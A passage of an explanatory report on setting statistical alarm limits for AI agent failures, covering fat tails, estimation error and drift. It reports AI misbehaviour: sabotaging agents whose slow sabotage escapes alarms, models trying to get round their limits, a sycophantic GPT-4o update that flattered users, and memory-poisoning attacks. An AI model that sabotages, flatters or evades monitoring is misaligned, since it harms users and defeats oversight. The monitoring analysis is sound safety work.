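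An operator who can rule out a second peak gets a better bound. A distribution is single-peaked, or unimodal, if its probabilities rise to one peak and fall from there on. For such distributions the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality multiplies Chebyshev's bound by 4/9, provided that k is above about 1.63. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, proves it with elementary calculus and obtains at most 4/81, just under 5%, for days more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Ion and colleagues derive the one-sided version from it:

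P(Z ≥ k) ≤ (4/9) × 1/(1 + k²), for k of at least √(5/3), or about 1.29.

At k = 3 the bound is 4.4%. It assumes that the distribution has a single peak, but incidents of a typical size create a second one. If about 20 tasks fail on an ordinary day and a faulty tool description always breaks about 60 more, the daily counts cluster around 20 and 80. A 60-day log may contain no day with such an incident, so a histogram with one peak is weak evidence that the distribution has only one.

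### The chance of exceeding the limit

The table below compares three values of k for the invented service. Each percentage is the chance of a false alarm on a given day, meaning that the limit is exceeded even though nothing about the service has changed.

| k | Limit (failures a day) | Normal distribution | Single-peaked distribution, at most | Any distribution, at most (Cantelli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
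| 2 | 30 | 2.3% (one day in 44) | 8.9% (one in 11) | 20% (one in 5) |
| 3 | 35 | 0.135% (one in 741) | 4.4% (one in 23) | 10% (one in 10) |
| 5 | 45 | 0.00003% (one in 3.5 million) | 1.7% (one in 59) | 3.8% (one in 26) |

Raising k from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about 4,700 times rarer under a normal distribution, but it reduces Cantelli's bound only by a factor of 2.6. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% with Cantelli's inequality requires 1 + k² = 100, so k is about 10 and the limit is 70 failures. Guaranteeing the 0.135% that people often associate with three standard deviations requires a k of about 27 and a limit of 156. If the distribution is single-peaked, a k of about 6.6 is enough for the first guarantee and about 18 for the second.

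The true figure for a particular service usually lies between the columns, and even a small variation in the failure rate can move it away from the normal one. Suppose failures are independent within each day but their underlying rate varies a little from day to day. The negative binomial distribution is a standard model for such counts. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, it gives a 2.5% chance of more than 30 failures, close to the normal figure. The chance of more than 35 is 0.27%, twice the normal figure. More than 45 failures would occur about once in 99,000 days, compared with once in 3.5 million under the normal distribution. The negative binomial has a thin tail, so these gaps come only from its slight skew to the right, and fat tails make them much wider.

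The figures in days are average run lengths, which *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) describes as the traditional measure of a chart's performance. If days are independent and each has probability p of a false alarm, the average wait is 1/p days. Individual waits vary widely, so even with an average of 741 days, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 39%, and half of all waits end within 514 days. Auburn University's course notes count false alarms at both limits, so they give a rate of 27 in 10,000 samples, or one in 370, for a normal distribution. The invented operator would get the same rate after adding the lower limit of 5.

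### Limits from an estimated mean and standard deviation

These probabilities apply when the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. An operator with a 60-day log can only estimate them, which makes false alarms more frequent on average than the table shows.

For independent, normally distributed counts there is an exact correction, called a prediction interval. The next day's count differs from the mean of the log for two reasons. The day has its own scatter, with variance σ², and the mean of n days has an error, with variance σ²/n. Together the variance is σ²(1 + 1/n). The standard deviation s is also an estimate, so the multiple must come from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the bell curve. The upper limit is

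m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where m is the mean of the log and t is the quantile for the chosen probability.

With a 60-day reference period and a 0.135% daily chance of a false alarm, t is 3.13 and the limit is 35.8. An operator who keeps the limit at 35 will have a false alarm about once every 470 days instead of once every 741. With a 10-day reference period, a limit three sample standard deviations above the mean would cause a false alarm about every 107 days, and keeping the daily chance at 0.135% would take 4.3 standard deviations.

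These figures are averages over all the 60-day periods the operator might have drawn, but the operator sets the limit from only one. The standard error of the limit is about 1.5 failures, mostly from the error in s. If the true distribution has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, a limit one standard error too low, at 33.5, gives a false alarm about every 290 days. A limit one standard error too high, at 36.5, gives one every 2,070 days and takes longer to reveal a real change. Autocorrelated or clustered failures widen this range.

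Chebyshev's inequality also has a version for estimates, which Saw, Yang and Mo published in 1984. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, state it as

P(|X − m| ≥ ks) ≤ (1/(n + 1)) × ⌊(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nk²)/(n²k²)⌋,

where X is the next observation and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

The proof groups the n logged days with the next day and measures each day's distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation (computed by dividing by n + 1). The squares of these n + 1 distances always add up to n + 1, so at most (n + 1)/c² of the days can lie c or more units from the mean. If the days are independent and come from the same distribution, the next day is equally likely to be any member of the group. Its chance of lying that far out is therefore at most the largest possible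 number of such days divided by n + 1. Algebra then replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with those of the first n days.

For 60 days and k = 3, the bound is 7/61, or 11.5%, barely more than the 11.1% for a known mean and standard deviation. At k = 5 it is 3/61, or 4.9%, compared with 4%. Above a k of about 7.9 it stays at 1/61, or 1.6%, however high the limit, because the 60 logged days and the new one are all equally likely to be the most extreme, and we can't tell from the log how extreme that day can be. A 1% guarantee needs at least 99 days of data, and a 0.135% guarantee needs at least 740.

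The proof never uses the true variance, so the bound holds even for distributions so fat-tailed that their variance is infinite. However, it does require the next day's data to come from the same source as the log.

### Why a short record cannot flag its own worst day

If the reference period has 10 days or fewer, an operator cannot remove unusual days from it by calculating the limit from the whole period with k = 3, because no day can be above that limit.

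Let d be the amount by which the largest of n observations exceeds their mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and then it is d²/(n − 1). The sum of all n squares is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), or d² × n/(n − 1). By definition that sum also equals (n − 1)s². Rearranging gives

d ≤ s × (n − 1)/√n.

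In a reference period of n = 10 days, no day can be more than 9/√10, or 2.85, sample standard deviations above the mean. If nine days have 20 failures each and the tenth has 1,000, the mean is 118 and the standard deviation is 310. With k = 3 the limit is 1,048, so the day with 1,000 failures is not flagged. With 11 days the maximum rises to 3.02, and a day can be flagged, but only in the most extreme case. For k = 5, a flag is possible only if the reference period has at least 27 days. With 60 days the maximum is 7.6.

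The solution is to leave the day under test out of the mean and standard deviation. Helm and colleagues do this by comparing each observation only with earlier ones. To remove bad days from a reference period, the operator can compare each day with limits calculated from all the others. This works well for a single bad day, but two or three similar bad days can still go undetected because each inflates the standard deviation used to test the others.

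### Choosing k

A lower k catches more real changes but also triggers more needless investigations. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, Shewhart thought the right balance depended largely on the cost of looking for causes that aren't there, and he settled on three standard deviations for theoretical, empirical and practical reasons. Michel Baudin's blog (2024) quotes Shewhart's simpler explanation that the resulting false-alarm rate was about what engineers customarily used. These reasons don't account for the costs of running AI agents, so an operator should work those out.

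Suppose an investigation at the invented service costs $2,000, and once a year something raises the mean from 20 to 30 failures a day until an alarm leads to a repair. If counts are normal with a standard deviation of 5, the daily chance of an alarm after this change is 50% at k = 2, 16% at k = 3 and 0.135% at k = 5, so the average delay is 2 days, 6.3 days and 741 days respectively. False alarms cost about $16,600 a year at k = 2, $1,000 at k = 3 and almost nothing at k = 5.

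If each extra failure costs $10, every day of delay costs $100. False alarms and delay together cost about $16,800 at k = 2 and $1,600 at k = 3, while at k = 5 the delay alone costs $74,000. If each extra failure costs $1,000, k = 2 is cheapest at about $37,000, compared with $64,000 for k = 3. k = 2 and k = 3 cost the same when each extra failure costs about $360.

The size of the change matters as much as its cost. If the mean jumps to 50, the k = 5 limit of 45 has an 84% chance of catching it on the first day, which may be enough for an operator who cares only about large incidents. Helm and colleagues tried all three values of k in simulations of agents that exchange answers, one of which began to sabotage the others. They ran each scenario 100 times, using a simple formula in place of the language model. When the sabotage reached full strength within 100 rounds, alarms rose sharply at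 every k. When it took 800 rounds, the alarm rate at k = 5 was almost the same as with no sabotage, partly because the reference period rolled forward and came to include data from the sabotage.

The cost comparison also assumes a bell curve. In Cantelli's worst case, k = 3 would produce about 36 false alarms a year and cost $73,000 in investigations, compared with $1,000 under a bell curve. An operator can check the assumption within a few months by counting false alarms. Three in the first 60 days would be very unlikely if the true rate were one every 741 days.

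## What fat tails do to the stated confidence

The 99.9% confidence that operators attach to a limit of three standard deviations assumes the data follow a bell curve. If daily counts or losses have a fat tail, they will exceed the limit more often than that figure implies, and by larger amounts. Nobody knows yet how fat the tail is for AI agents. The reasons to expect a fat one are the ways agents' failures might spread and measurements from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity.

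### How AI failures could become fat-tailed

Losses can multiply along a chain of actions. Suppose the damage from an error doubles each time one agent hands its work to the next, unless the receiving agent catches the error, and suppose an error gets past each agent with probability q. It survives n hand-offs with probability qⁿ, and by then the damage is 2ⁿ times what it was at the start. Each doubling of the damage therefore multiplies the probability by the same factor, q, which makes the tail a power law with

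ξ = ln 2 / ln(1/q).

If agents catch three errors in four, ξ is 1/2 and the variance is already infinite. If they catch only half, ξ is 1 and the mean is infinite too. (A real chain has a last agent, which cuts the tail off somewhere.)

The example assumes that agents often pass errors on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same assumption, on the grounds that a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input that a human colleague might question. Measurements don't always support this assumption. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which models refined each other's answers. In chains of three agents, the score for factual errors fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

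This is good evidence against the idea that errors always grow, but weaker evidence about the tail. In the doubling example with a 70% chance of catching each error, the expected damage from errors not yet caught shrinks by 40% at every hand-off, but ξ is still 0.58. The tail depends on the few chains in which nobody catches the error, and those chains have little effect on an average over all chains.

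In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured the whole distribution of cascade sizes, or how much activity each initial claim set off. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. The cascade sizes followed power laws with a cut-off at the top, and the fitted exponents correspond to a ξ between 0.5 and 1 below the cut-off. The activity consisted of delegations, revisions, contradictions and merges, and Venkatesh and Cui consider large cascades essential for complex problems. Their result shows that activity among agents can spread in a fat-tailed way, but it doesn't show whether harm does.

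A single fault can also affect many sessions at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with a hurricane, whose damage increases with a physical intensity that insurers can measure. A regression in a widely used model affects every company that deployed it, with no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

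Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the variance that such a fault leaves behind. Let q now be the probability of a shared fault on a given day, s the average loss per task on a day with the fault, and d the average loss on other days. As the number of tasks grows, the variance of the day's average loss per task approaches

q(1 − q)(s − d)².

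Suppose the invented service normally loses 0.2 cents per task, but on one day in 1,000 a shared fault raises the loss to $1 per task. The long-run average is then about 0.3 cents per task, but the standard deviation of a day's average is at least about 3.2 cents, however many tasks the service handles.

With one fault of fixed size, there are only two kinds of day, so the daily number of failures doesn't follow a power law. The tail becomes fat if the number of tasks a fault affects varies enormously. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists firm sizes among the quantities with ξ near 1. If the invented service's customers vary in size like that, and each fault breaks the settings of one randomly chosen customer, the number of failures per fault has the same tail, up to the ceiling of 100,000 tasks a day.

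A third possibility is that a small change tips the system into another regime. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a parameter, such as the intensity of attacks on a system, that fluctuates around a critical value. The system stays near a safe state, with zero loss, until the parameter exceeds that value. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, with a loss that depends on the length of the jump. Perrier concludes that losses in this model have a tail like that of a Pareto distribution, which is a pure power law above some minimum. The model is theoretical and includes no data from AI systems.

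Perrier's equations support this conclusion only under extra conditions. Suppose the parameter overshoots the critical value by d, the length of the resulting jump grows as d^(−m) when d approaches zero, and the loss is the jump length raised to the power p. Losses above y then come from overshoots smaller than about y^(−1/(mp)). If the parameter has a smooth distribution, the probability of such a small overshoot is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)), so large losses follow a power law with ξ = mp.

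In Perrier's working example, however, the jump grows as the square root of the overshoot d, so large losses occur only with large overshoots. The losses therefore have a fat tail only if the parameter does. If the parameter follows a bell curve and the loss is the square of the jump, the loss is proportional to the overshoot and its tail is as thin as the bell curve's.

### Measured tails

No one seems to have fitted a distribution to losses from AI agents. Xu and colleagues state that closed claim histories for agents do not exist yet, and they test their pricing method partly on a simulated portfolio. Trout and colleagues warn that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" but don't fit a tail either. As evidence that severity is rising, they cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and a solar company that by 2025 was suing Google over AI search results it blamed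 for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. A few chosen cases can't establish a trend. Their own index of incidents also roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, and with more incidents the largest loss would tend to rise even if the distribution of losses didn't change.

AI incident databases are larger, but they don't record losses in a form that can be used to estimate ξ. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 96% of self-driving car incidents rated negligible or minor, and only three rated substantial. Even if the exact losses were known, three substantial incidents would be too few to estimate the tail.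 Ratings also depend on who reports the incident. In the *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), web service operators report most of their failures as low severity, while most failures in user reports are rated medium.

*RiskNet* (2026) reports a power law, with an exponent of about 2.53, in the number of news reports per AI incident. This number measures publicity, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer may get more coverage than a costly error in a company's accounts.

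Cyber losses are the closest analogue with losses measured in money. Most of this literature reports the exponent 1/ξ rather than ξ, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Chen and Wang's review cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, or a ξ between about 1.4 and 1.7. For operational losses at banks, such as fraud and processing errors, the exponents range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six are below 1, where the mean is infinite, but only two are significantly below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found exponents below 1 in cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, largely regardless of business sector.

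The newest estimate concerns events with several victims, which resemble a fault copied across many customers. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into more than 150 such events. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which puts ξ between about 1.2 and 1.4. They measured size by the number of victims, weighted by year, because insured amounts leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit. This is a reasonable proxy for cost, since all four known catastrophes of the period are among the ten largest events by victims. It is also rough, since Henderson and colleagues assume that two events with equally many victims can differ tenfold in cost. They claim only that a power law is plausible.

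A safety report on AI agents can use these values of ξ as a warning about what can happen when many companies share software, and as a range of tails for testing a proposed limit. It should not copy them as its own estimates.

### Coverage when the variance is finite

Fat tails can make the stated confidence too high even when the variance is finite. For example, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5 (ξ = 0.4) has a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.49, and its probability of exceeding any x above 1 is x^(−2.5). A limit set three standard deviations above the mean is 6.14. The chance of a day above that limit is 6.14^(−2.5), or 1.07%, about eight times the 0.135% for a normal distribution.

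The second case is the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails with ξ of 1/3. The table gives the chance of exceeding the limit under each distribution, shifted and scaled to match the invented service's mean of 20 and standard deviation of 5.

| k | Limit (failures a day) | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Pareto, exponent 2.5 |
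|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.3% (one day in 44) | 2.0% (one in 49) | 2.1% (one in 47) |
| 3 | 35 | 0.135% (one in 741) | 0.69% (one in 144) | 1.07% (one in 93) |
| 5 | 45 | 0.00003% (one in 3.5 million) | 0.16% (one in 617) | 0.40% (one in 251) |

Values from the fat-tailed distributions exceed the two-standard-deviation limit slightly less often than values from the normal one. An operator who tests the normal assumption by counting days above 30 will therefore find nothing wrong. Counting days above 35 is a better test, but it takes time, because under the Pareto distribution a 60-day period has a 52% chance of containing no such day.

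At five standard deviations, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 5,600 times the normal figure under the t distribution and 13,900 times under the Pareto. All these figures are within Cantelli's bound, which is 10% at k = 3. A limit at k = 3 has a stated confidence of 99.9% because the calculation assumes a normal distribution, but its actual coverage is 99.3% under the t distribution and 98.9% under the Pareto. To bring the chance back to 0.135%, the operator would need to set the limit at 5.3 standard deviations under the t distribution, or at 8.3 under the Pareto, which is about 62 failures.

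Fat tails also make exceedances larger. If the counts are normal, days with more than 35 failures average about 36. They average 43 under the t distribution and 49 under the Pareto distribution. An operator with enough staff for slightly more than 35 failures is prepared only for the normal case.

These figures assume that the operator knows the true standard deviation. With a fat tail, a short log usually gives too low an estimate, because rare days supply much of the variance. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5, days so extreme that they occur less than once in 60 days on average supply 80% of the variance, and 36% of 60-day logs contain no such day. An operator with one of those logs would estimate the standard deviation at roughly 2.2 instead of 5 and set the limit at about 26 instead of 35. The service would exceed that limit on one day in 24. The operator would probably conclude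 that the service had got worse after the reference period, when the log had missed the extreme days by chance.

### When the variance is infinite

Once ξ exceeds 1/2, the standard deviation has no true value to settle towards, so it keeps growing with the log. The largest of n losses is typically proportional to n^ξ, and its square makes up a large part of the sum of squares. Dividing that sum by n and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation that grows roughly as

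n^(ξ − 1/2).

With ξ at 0.7, this is n^0.2, so a log 32 times as long has about twice the standard deviation. If an operator's log grew from 60 days to a little over five years, the margin above the mean would roughly double, even if nothing about the service had changed. The standard deviation grows unevenly. It falls slowly for months, then jumps when a new record loss arrives.

The chance of exceeding the limit then depends on the length of the log. Doubling a high limit at this ξ cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was, so the mean plus three standard deviations gives a different level of confidence after two months than after five years, and neither level is the 99.9% from the bell curve. If ξ is 1 or more, as in the cyber estimates, even the sample mean keeps growing as the log gets longer.

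Chen and Wang accept that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that capping them can give varying or misleading results. The results depend on where the cap is set. At ξ = 0.7, raising a distant cap tenfold nearly doubles the standard deviation. A cap that the operator enforces, such as a maximum payment, is real information, but if the cap is chosen only to make the variance finite, the limit is determined by a guess.

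The earlier bound of 11.5% for a 60-day log and k = 3 still holds when the variance is infinite, but it is far above 0.1%.

### How much data a fat-tailed mean needs

Even when fat-tailed losses have a finite mean, a log may be far too short to estimate it. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how slowly the average settles. Let M(n) be the expected distance between the sum of n independent observations and its mean. Taleb defines a number κ (kappa) by

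M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For a bell curve, κ is 0, so the error of the sum grows as √n and the error of the average shrinks as 1/√n. At κ = 1, the error of the sum grows as fast as n, so more data don't improve the average.

For a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5, Taleb's table gives a κ of 0.341 over 100 observations. Averaging 100 losses from this distribution reduces the error by a factor of 6.2, compared with 10 for a normal distribution. That is about the same reduction as averaging 39 normally distributed losses. With an exponent of 1.25, or a ξ of 0.8, κ is 0.771, and averaging 100 losses reduces the error only as much as averaging between five and six normally distributed ones. Taleb considers the normal approximation highly unreliable when κ is above 0.15. Even the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds that threshold, with a κ of 0.159 over 100 observations.

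Taleb also writes in the same paper that this t distribution requires 120 observations to match 30 from a bell curve. That number comes from a shortcut formula. His own definition and table give about 45, which is still more than the bell curve requires.

An operator can read the required sample size off the table only if they know the exponent. With no restriction on the tail, no amount of data gives an upper bound on the mean.

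### One extreme day hides the next

In the invented example, one day with 100 failures in the reference period raised the limit from 35 to 56. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, calls this effect masking, because one anomaly hides another. If the broken tool had caused 500 failures that day, the limit would have risen to 215, and a later day with 200 failures, ten times the usual number, would not have set off an alarm.

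An operator who has fixed the tool can remove that day from the data, but this is often a mistake in a fat-tailed process, because the same process produces both ordinary and extreme days and will produce more extreme ones.

A common fix is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of each day's absolute distance from the overall median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) compares such measures by their breakdown value, the share of bad data they can withstand. This is about 50% for the median and the MAD, but 0% for the standard deviation, because a single outlier can make it arbitrarily large. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normal.

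In the log with the 500-failure day, the median stays near 20 and the MAD near 3.4. The limit is 20 + 3 × 1.4826 × 3.4, or about 35, so the day with 200 failures sets off an alarm instead of being masked by the 500-failure day.

It doesn't repair the stated confidence, because the MAD depends on the middle of the data and ignores how far out the tail goes. For the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding the median plus three scaled MADs is 2.1%. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5 it is 11%, or about one day in nine. Both are worse than the figures for the true mean and standard deviation. (Cantelli's bound doesn't apply, since this limit uses neither.)

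The MAD can fail completely for losses. In the invented log, 1,199 of the 1,200 losses are $10, so the median is $10, the MAD is zero, and the limit is $10. The limit would be the same whether the mistaken payment was $11 or $1 billion, so it can help us notice an unusual loss but can't tell us how large the next one could be.

### Can three-sigma limits do without probabilities?

Defenders of control charts answer most of this by denying that three-sigma limits are probability limits. Wheeler's *Foundations of Shewhart's Charts* treats them as "action limits", which indicate when it is worth looking for a cause. Wheeler and Neave (2015), in *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, add that Shewhart compared his limits with the normal distribution only after he had chosen them. They trace the requirement that the data be normally distributed to E. S. Pearson in 1935, and argue that it is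 circular because people must know that a process is stable before they can fit a distribution to it, and the chart is the tool for finding that out.

Wheeler and Neave also claim that three-sigma limits filter out more than 98% of the noise under almost any realistic distribution. This holds in both fat-tailed examples, where the limit at k = 3 flags 0.69% and 1.07% of ordinary days. If each investigation costs $2,000, false alarms would cost the invented operator about $7,800 a year under the Pareto distribution, compared with $1,000 under a bell curve. That is a tolerable price for finding real faults, and it doesn't depend much on the distribution's exact shape, so the method works well as a rule for when to investigate.

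The defence doesn't cover an operator who writes "99.9% confidence" beside the limit. Wheeler and Neave quote W. Edwards Deming, a follower of Shewhart, who thought it "wrong to attach any particular figure to the probability" of a false signal, since no real process is perfectly steady. On that view, the report should omit the percentage. An auditor who needs one can't use the 98% instead, because it is also a probability calculated for particular, fixed distributions. It also allows an exceedance every 50 days, whereas the stated confidence implies one every 741 days.

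The defence is also weaker where a single missed event is very costly. Weighing needless searches against missed causes works when a missed cause does moderate damage each day until someone finds it. The mistaken $1 million payment added only one failure to that day's count, so a limit of 35 would almost certainly not have flagged it. A chart of daily losses would have flagged it, but only after the money had gone. If ξ is 1 or more, the expected loss from a miss is infinite and can't be meaningfully weighed against the cost of needless searches.

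An enforced cap on losses would let the operator choose k by comparing costs again. For example, if the hypothetical service blocks every payment above $10,000, one mistaken payment costs no more than five needless investigations.

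## What drift and version changes do to the stated confidence

Even if an operator chooses k well, allows for a fat tail and caps every payment, the limit can still fail because the service has changed since the log was recorded. Published accounts from two large developers suggest that it can be hard to find 60 days without a change to the service.

### What changes after launch

The most visible change is a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the boundaries it has been given. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model made about 85% fewer attempts than Opus 5 to get round its limits in simulated scenarios. An operator who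 adopted each version on its release day would have finished a 60-day reference period for Opus 5 just as they replaced it.

Improvements can also make a limit less useful. If a better model cut the invented service's mean from 20 failures a day to 10, a later fault could double the mean to 20, and the daily count would still almost never exceed the old limit of 35.

Operators also learn less from comparing versions when each version runs for only a short time. With 60 days on each and a standard deviation of 5, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.91 failures. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the increase is at least 2.3 failures a day, or 11%. If a version failed 5% more often, the operator would usually not detect the increase before the next version replaced it.

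Prompts and product settings can change much faster than models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from idle sessions. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
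- On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. This hurt coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Counting only these changes, the 60 days up to 19 April fall into six stretches, the longest lasting 22 days, and a mean over the whole period would not describe any of them. The changes also affected different users. The clearing bug, for example, occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the prompt instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

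Quality can also fall when nobody has changed the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

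Suppose the invented service had the same fault, and misrouted tasks failed ten times as often as the rest. With 0.8% of tasks misrouted, the mean would rise from 20 failures a day to 21.4, and failures would exceed an alarm limit of 35 about once in 300 days. If 16% were misrouted all day, the mean would be almost 49 and nearly every day would exceed the limit. An operator who used most of August as the reference period would have included the fault in the baseline, and the record would have contained no sign that misrouting could increase twentyfold.

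Misrouted requests were spread unevenly across users and platforms, which the overall share does not show. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. A change like this both raises the failure rate and makes failures cluster, so a bound that assumes independence is then wrong for two reasons. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a bound from one platform would have been poor evidence about another.

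An operator's own repairs also count as changes to the system. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Engineers removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the code that picks out likely words, which then sometimes returned completely wrong results. Pan and colleagues treat every software or policy change as a repair whose effect on failures needs measuring. They apply the same rule to self-modifying systems, counting each update the system keeps as a new version. Under this rule, an agent that learned from every day's work would start a new reference period every day.

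Even if the whole configuration were frozen, the failure rate would still change because the world outside keeps changing. Helm and colleagues simulated agents answering questions, some of whose correct answers changed over time. Agents that kept the first answer they learned soon fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, no better than chance. What users ask for also changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier.

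Attackers change their methods deliberately. Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers planted material in an agent's reference documents or memory, where it could later steer the agent's actions. A reference period without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried such an attack yet.

The grader can change while the service stays the same. Suppose the invented service really has 25 failures a day and an automated grader catches 80% of them, which gives the logged mean of 20. If the supplier upgrades the grader to catch 95%, the logged mean rises to almost 24, and the chance of logging more than 35 failures in a day becomes about nine times what it was.

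A grader can also miss a real change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback the next day.

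The evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. That was weak evidence, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. An update like this would leave the invented service's daily count at 20 if its failure rule didn't cover flattery.

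### A rise of 0.1 failures a day

Suppose the invented service's mean rises by 0.1 failures a day from the day its limit takes effect, while the daily counts still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single day's rise is one-fiftieth of the standard deviation, so nobody would see it on a chart.

The limit stays fixed at 35, so the chance of an alarm rises as the mean approaches it. After 60 days the mean is 26, the limit is (35 − 26)/5 = 1.8 standard deviations above it, and the daily chance of an alarm is 3.6%. Over those 60 days the operator has about an even chance of seeing at least one alarm, compared with 8% if nothing had changed.

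The operator can instead use a rolling limit, recalculated every day from the most recent 30 days. The average day in that window is 15.5 days old, so the window's mean is 1.55 failures below today's true mean. The trend also raises the standard deviation within the window slightly, to about 5.08. The limit therefore stays about 13.7 failures (3 × 5.08 − 1.55) above today's mean, however high that mean has climbed.

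| Days since the drift began | Mean failures a day | Chance of exceeding a fixed limit of 35 | Rolling 30-day limit | Chance of exceeding the rolling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.13% | 35 | 0.13% |
| 30 | 23 | 0.8% | 36.7 | 0.31% |
| 60 | 26 | 3.6% | 39.7 | 0.31% |
| 150 | 35 | 50% | 48.7 | 0.31% |
| 365 | 56.5 | almost 100% | 70.2 | 0.31% |

The rolling limit raises an alarm about once in 320 days while the daily number of failures nearly triples. These figures leave out sampling error, which is considerable in a 30-day window. Including it, the drifting service would set off a little over two alarms a year and a steady service about one, so the operator could hardly tell them apart.

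Both limits started with a stated confidence of 99.9%. The fixed limit's actual coverage is 98.8% over the first 60 days and only 41% over the first year. The rolling limit's coverage is 99.7% throughout, apart from sampling error, but it supports only the much weaker claim that tomorrow will probably not be much worse than the past month. An auditor who takes it to mean that the service is as safe as it was at launch will be badly wrong by the end of the year.

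### Fixed and rolling limits

A steeper trend makes a rolling limit more likely to raise an alarm only up to a point, because the trend also inflates the window's standard deviation. Once the whole window lies on a straight-line trend, the chance of an alarm is highest when the mean rises by about 0.41 failures a day. Even then, ignoring sampling error, the daily count exceeds the limit only about once in 130 days.

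Part of the remedy is to estimate the standard deviation from the moving range, which a trend barely affects. The rolling limit would then raise an alarm about once in 24 days at a rise of 0.41 a day, but still only about once in 280 days at a rise of 0.1 a day.

A rolling limit has only a short time to detect a sudden step. Suppose the mean jumps permanently from 20 to 30. On the first day, the chance of exceeding a 30-day rolling limit is 16%, the same as for the fixed limit. But each new day that enters the window increases its mean and standard deviation, which raises the limit. The chance falls below 3% by the fifth day and to about 0.4% by the tenth. The rolling limit misses the step about six times in ten, while the fixed limit, which keeps its 16% chance every day, would miss it for 30 days running less than 1% of the time.

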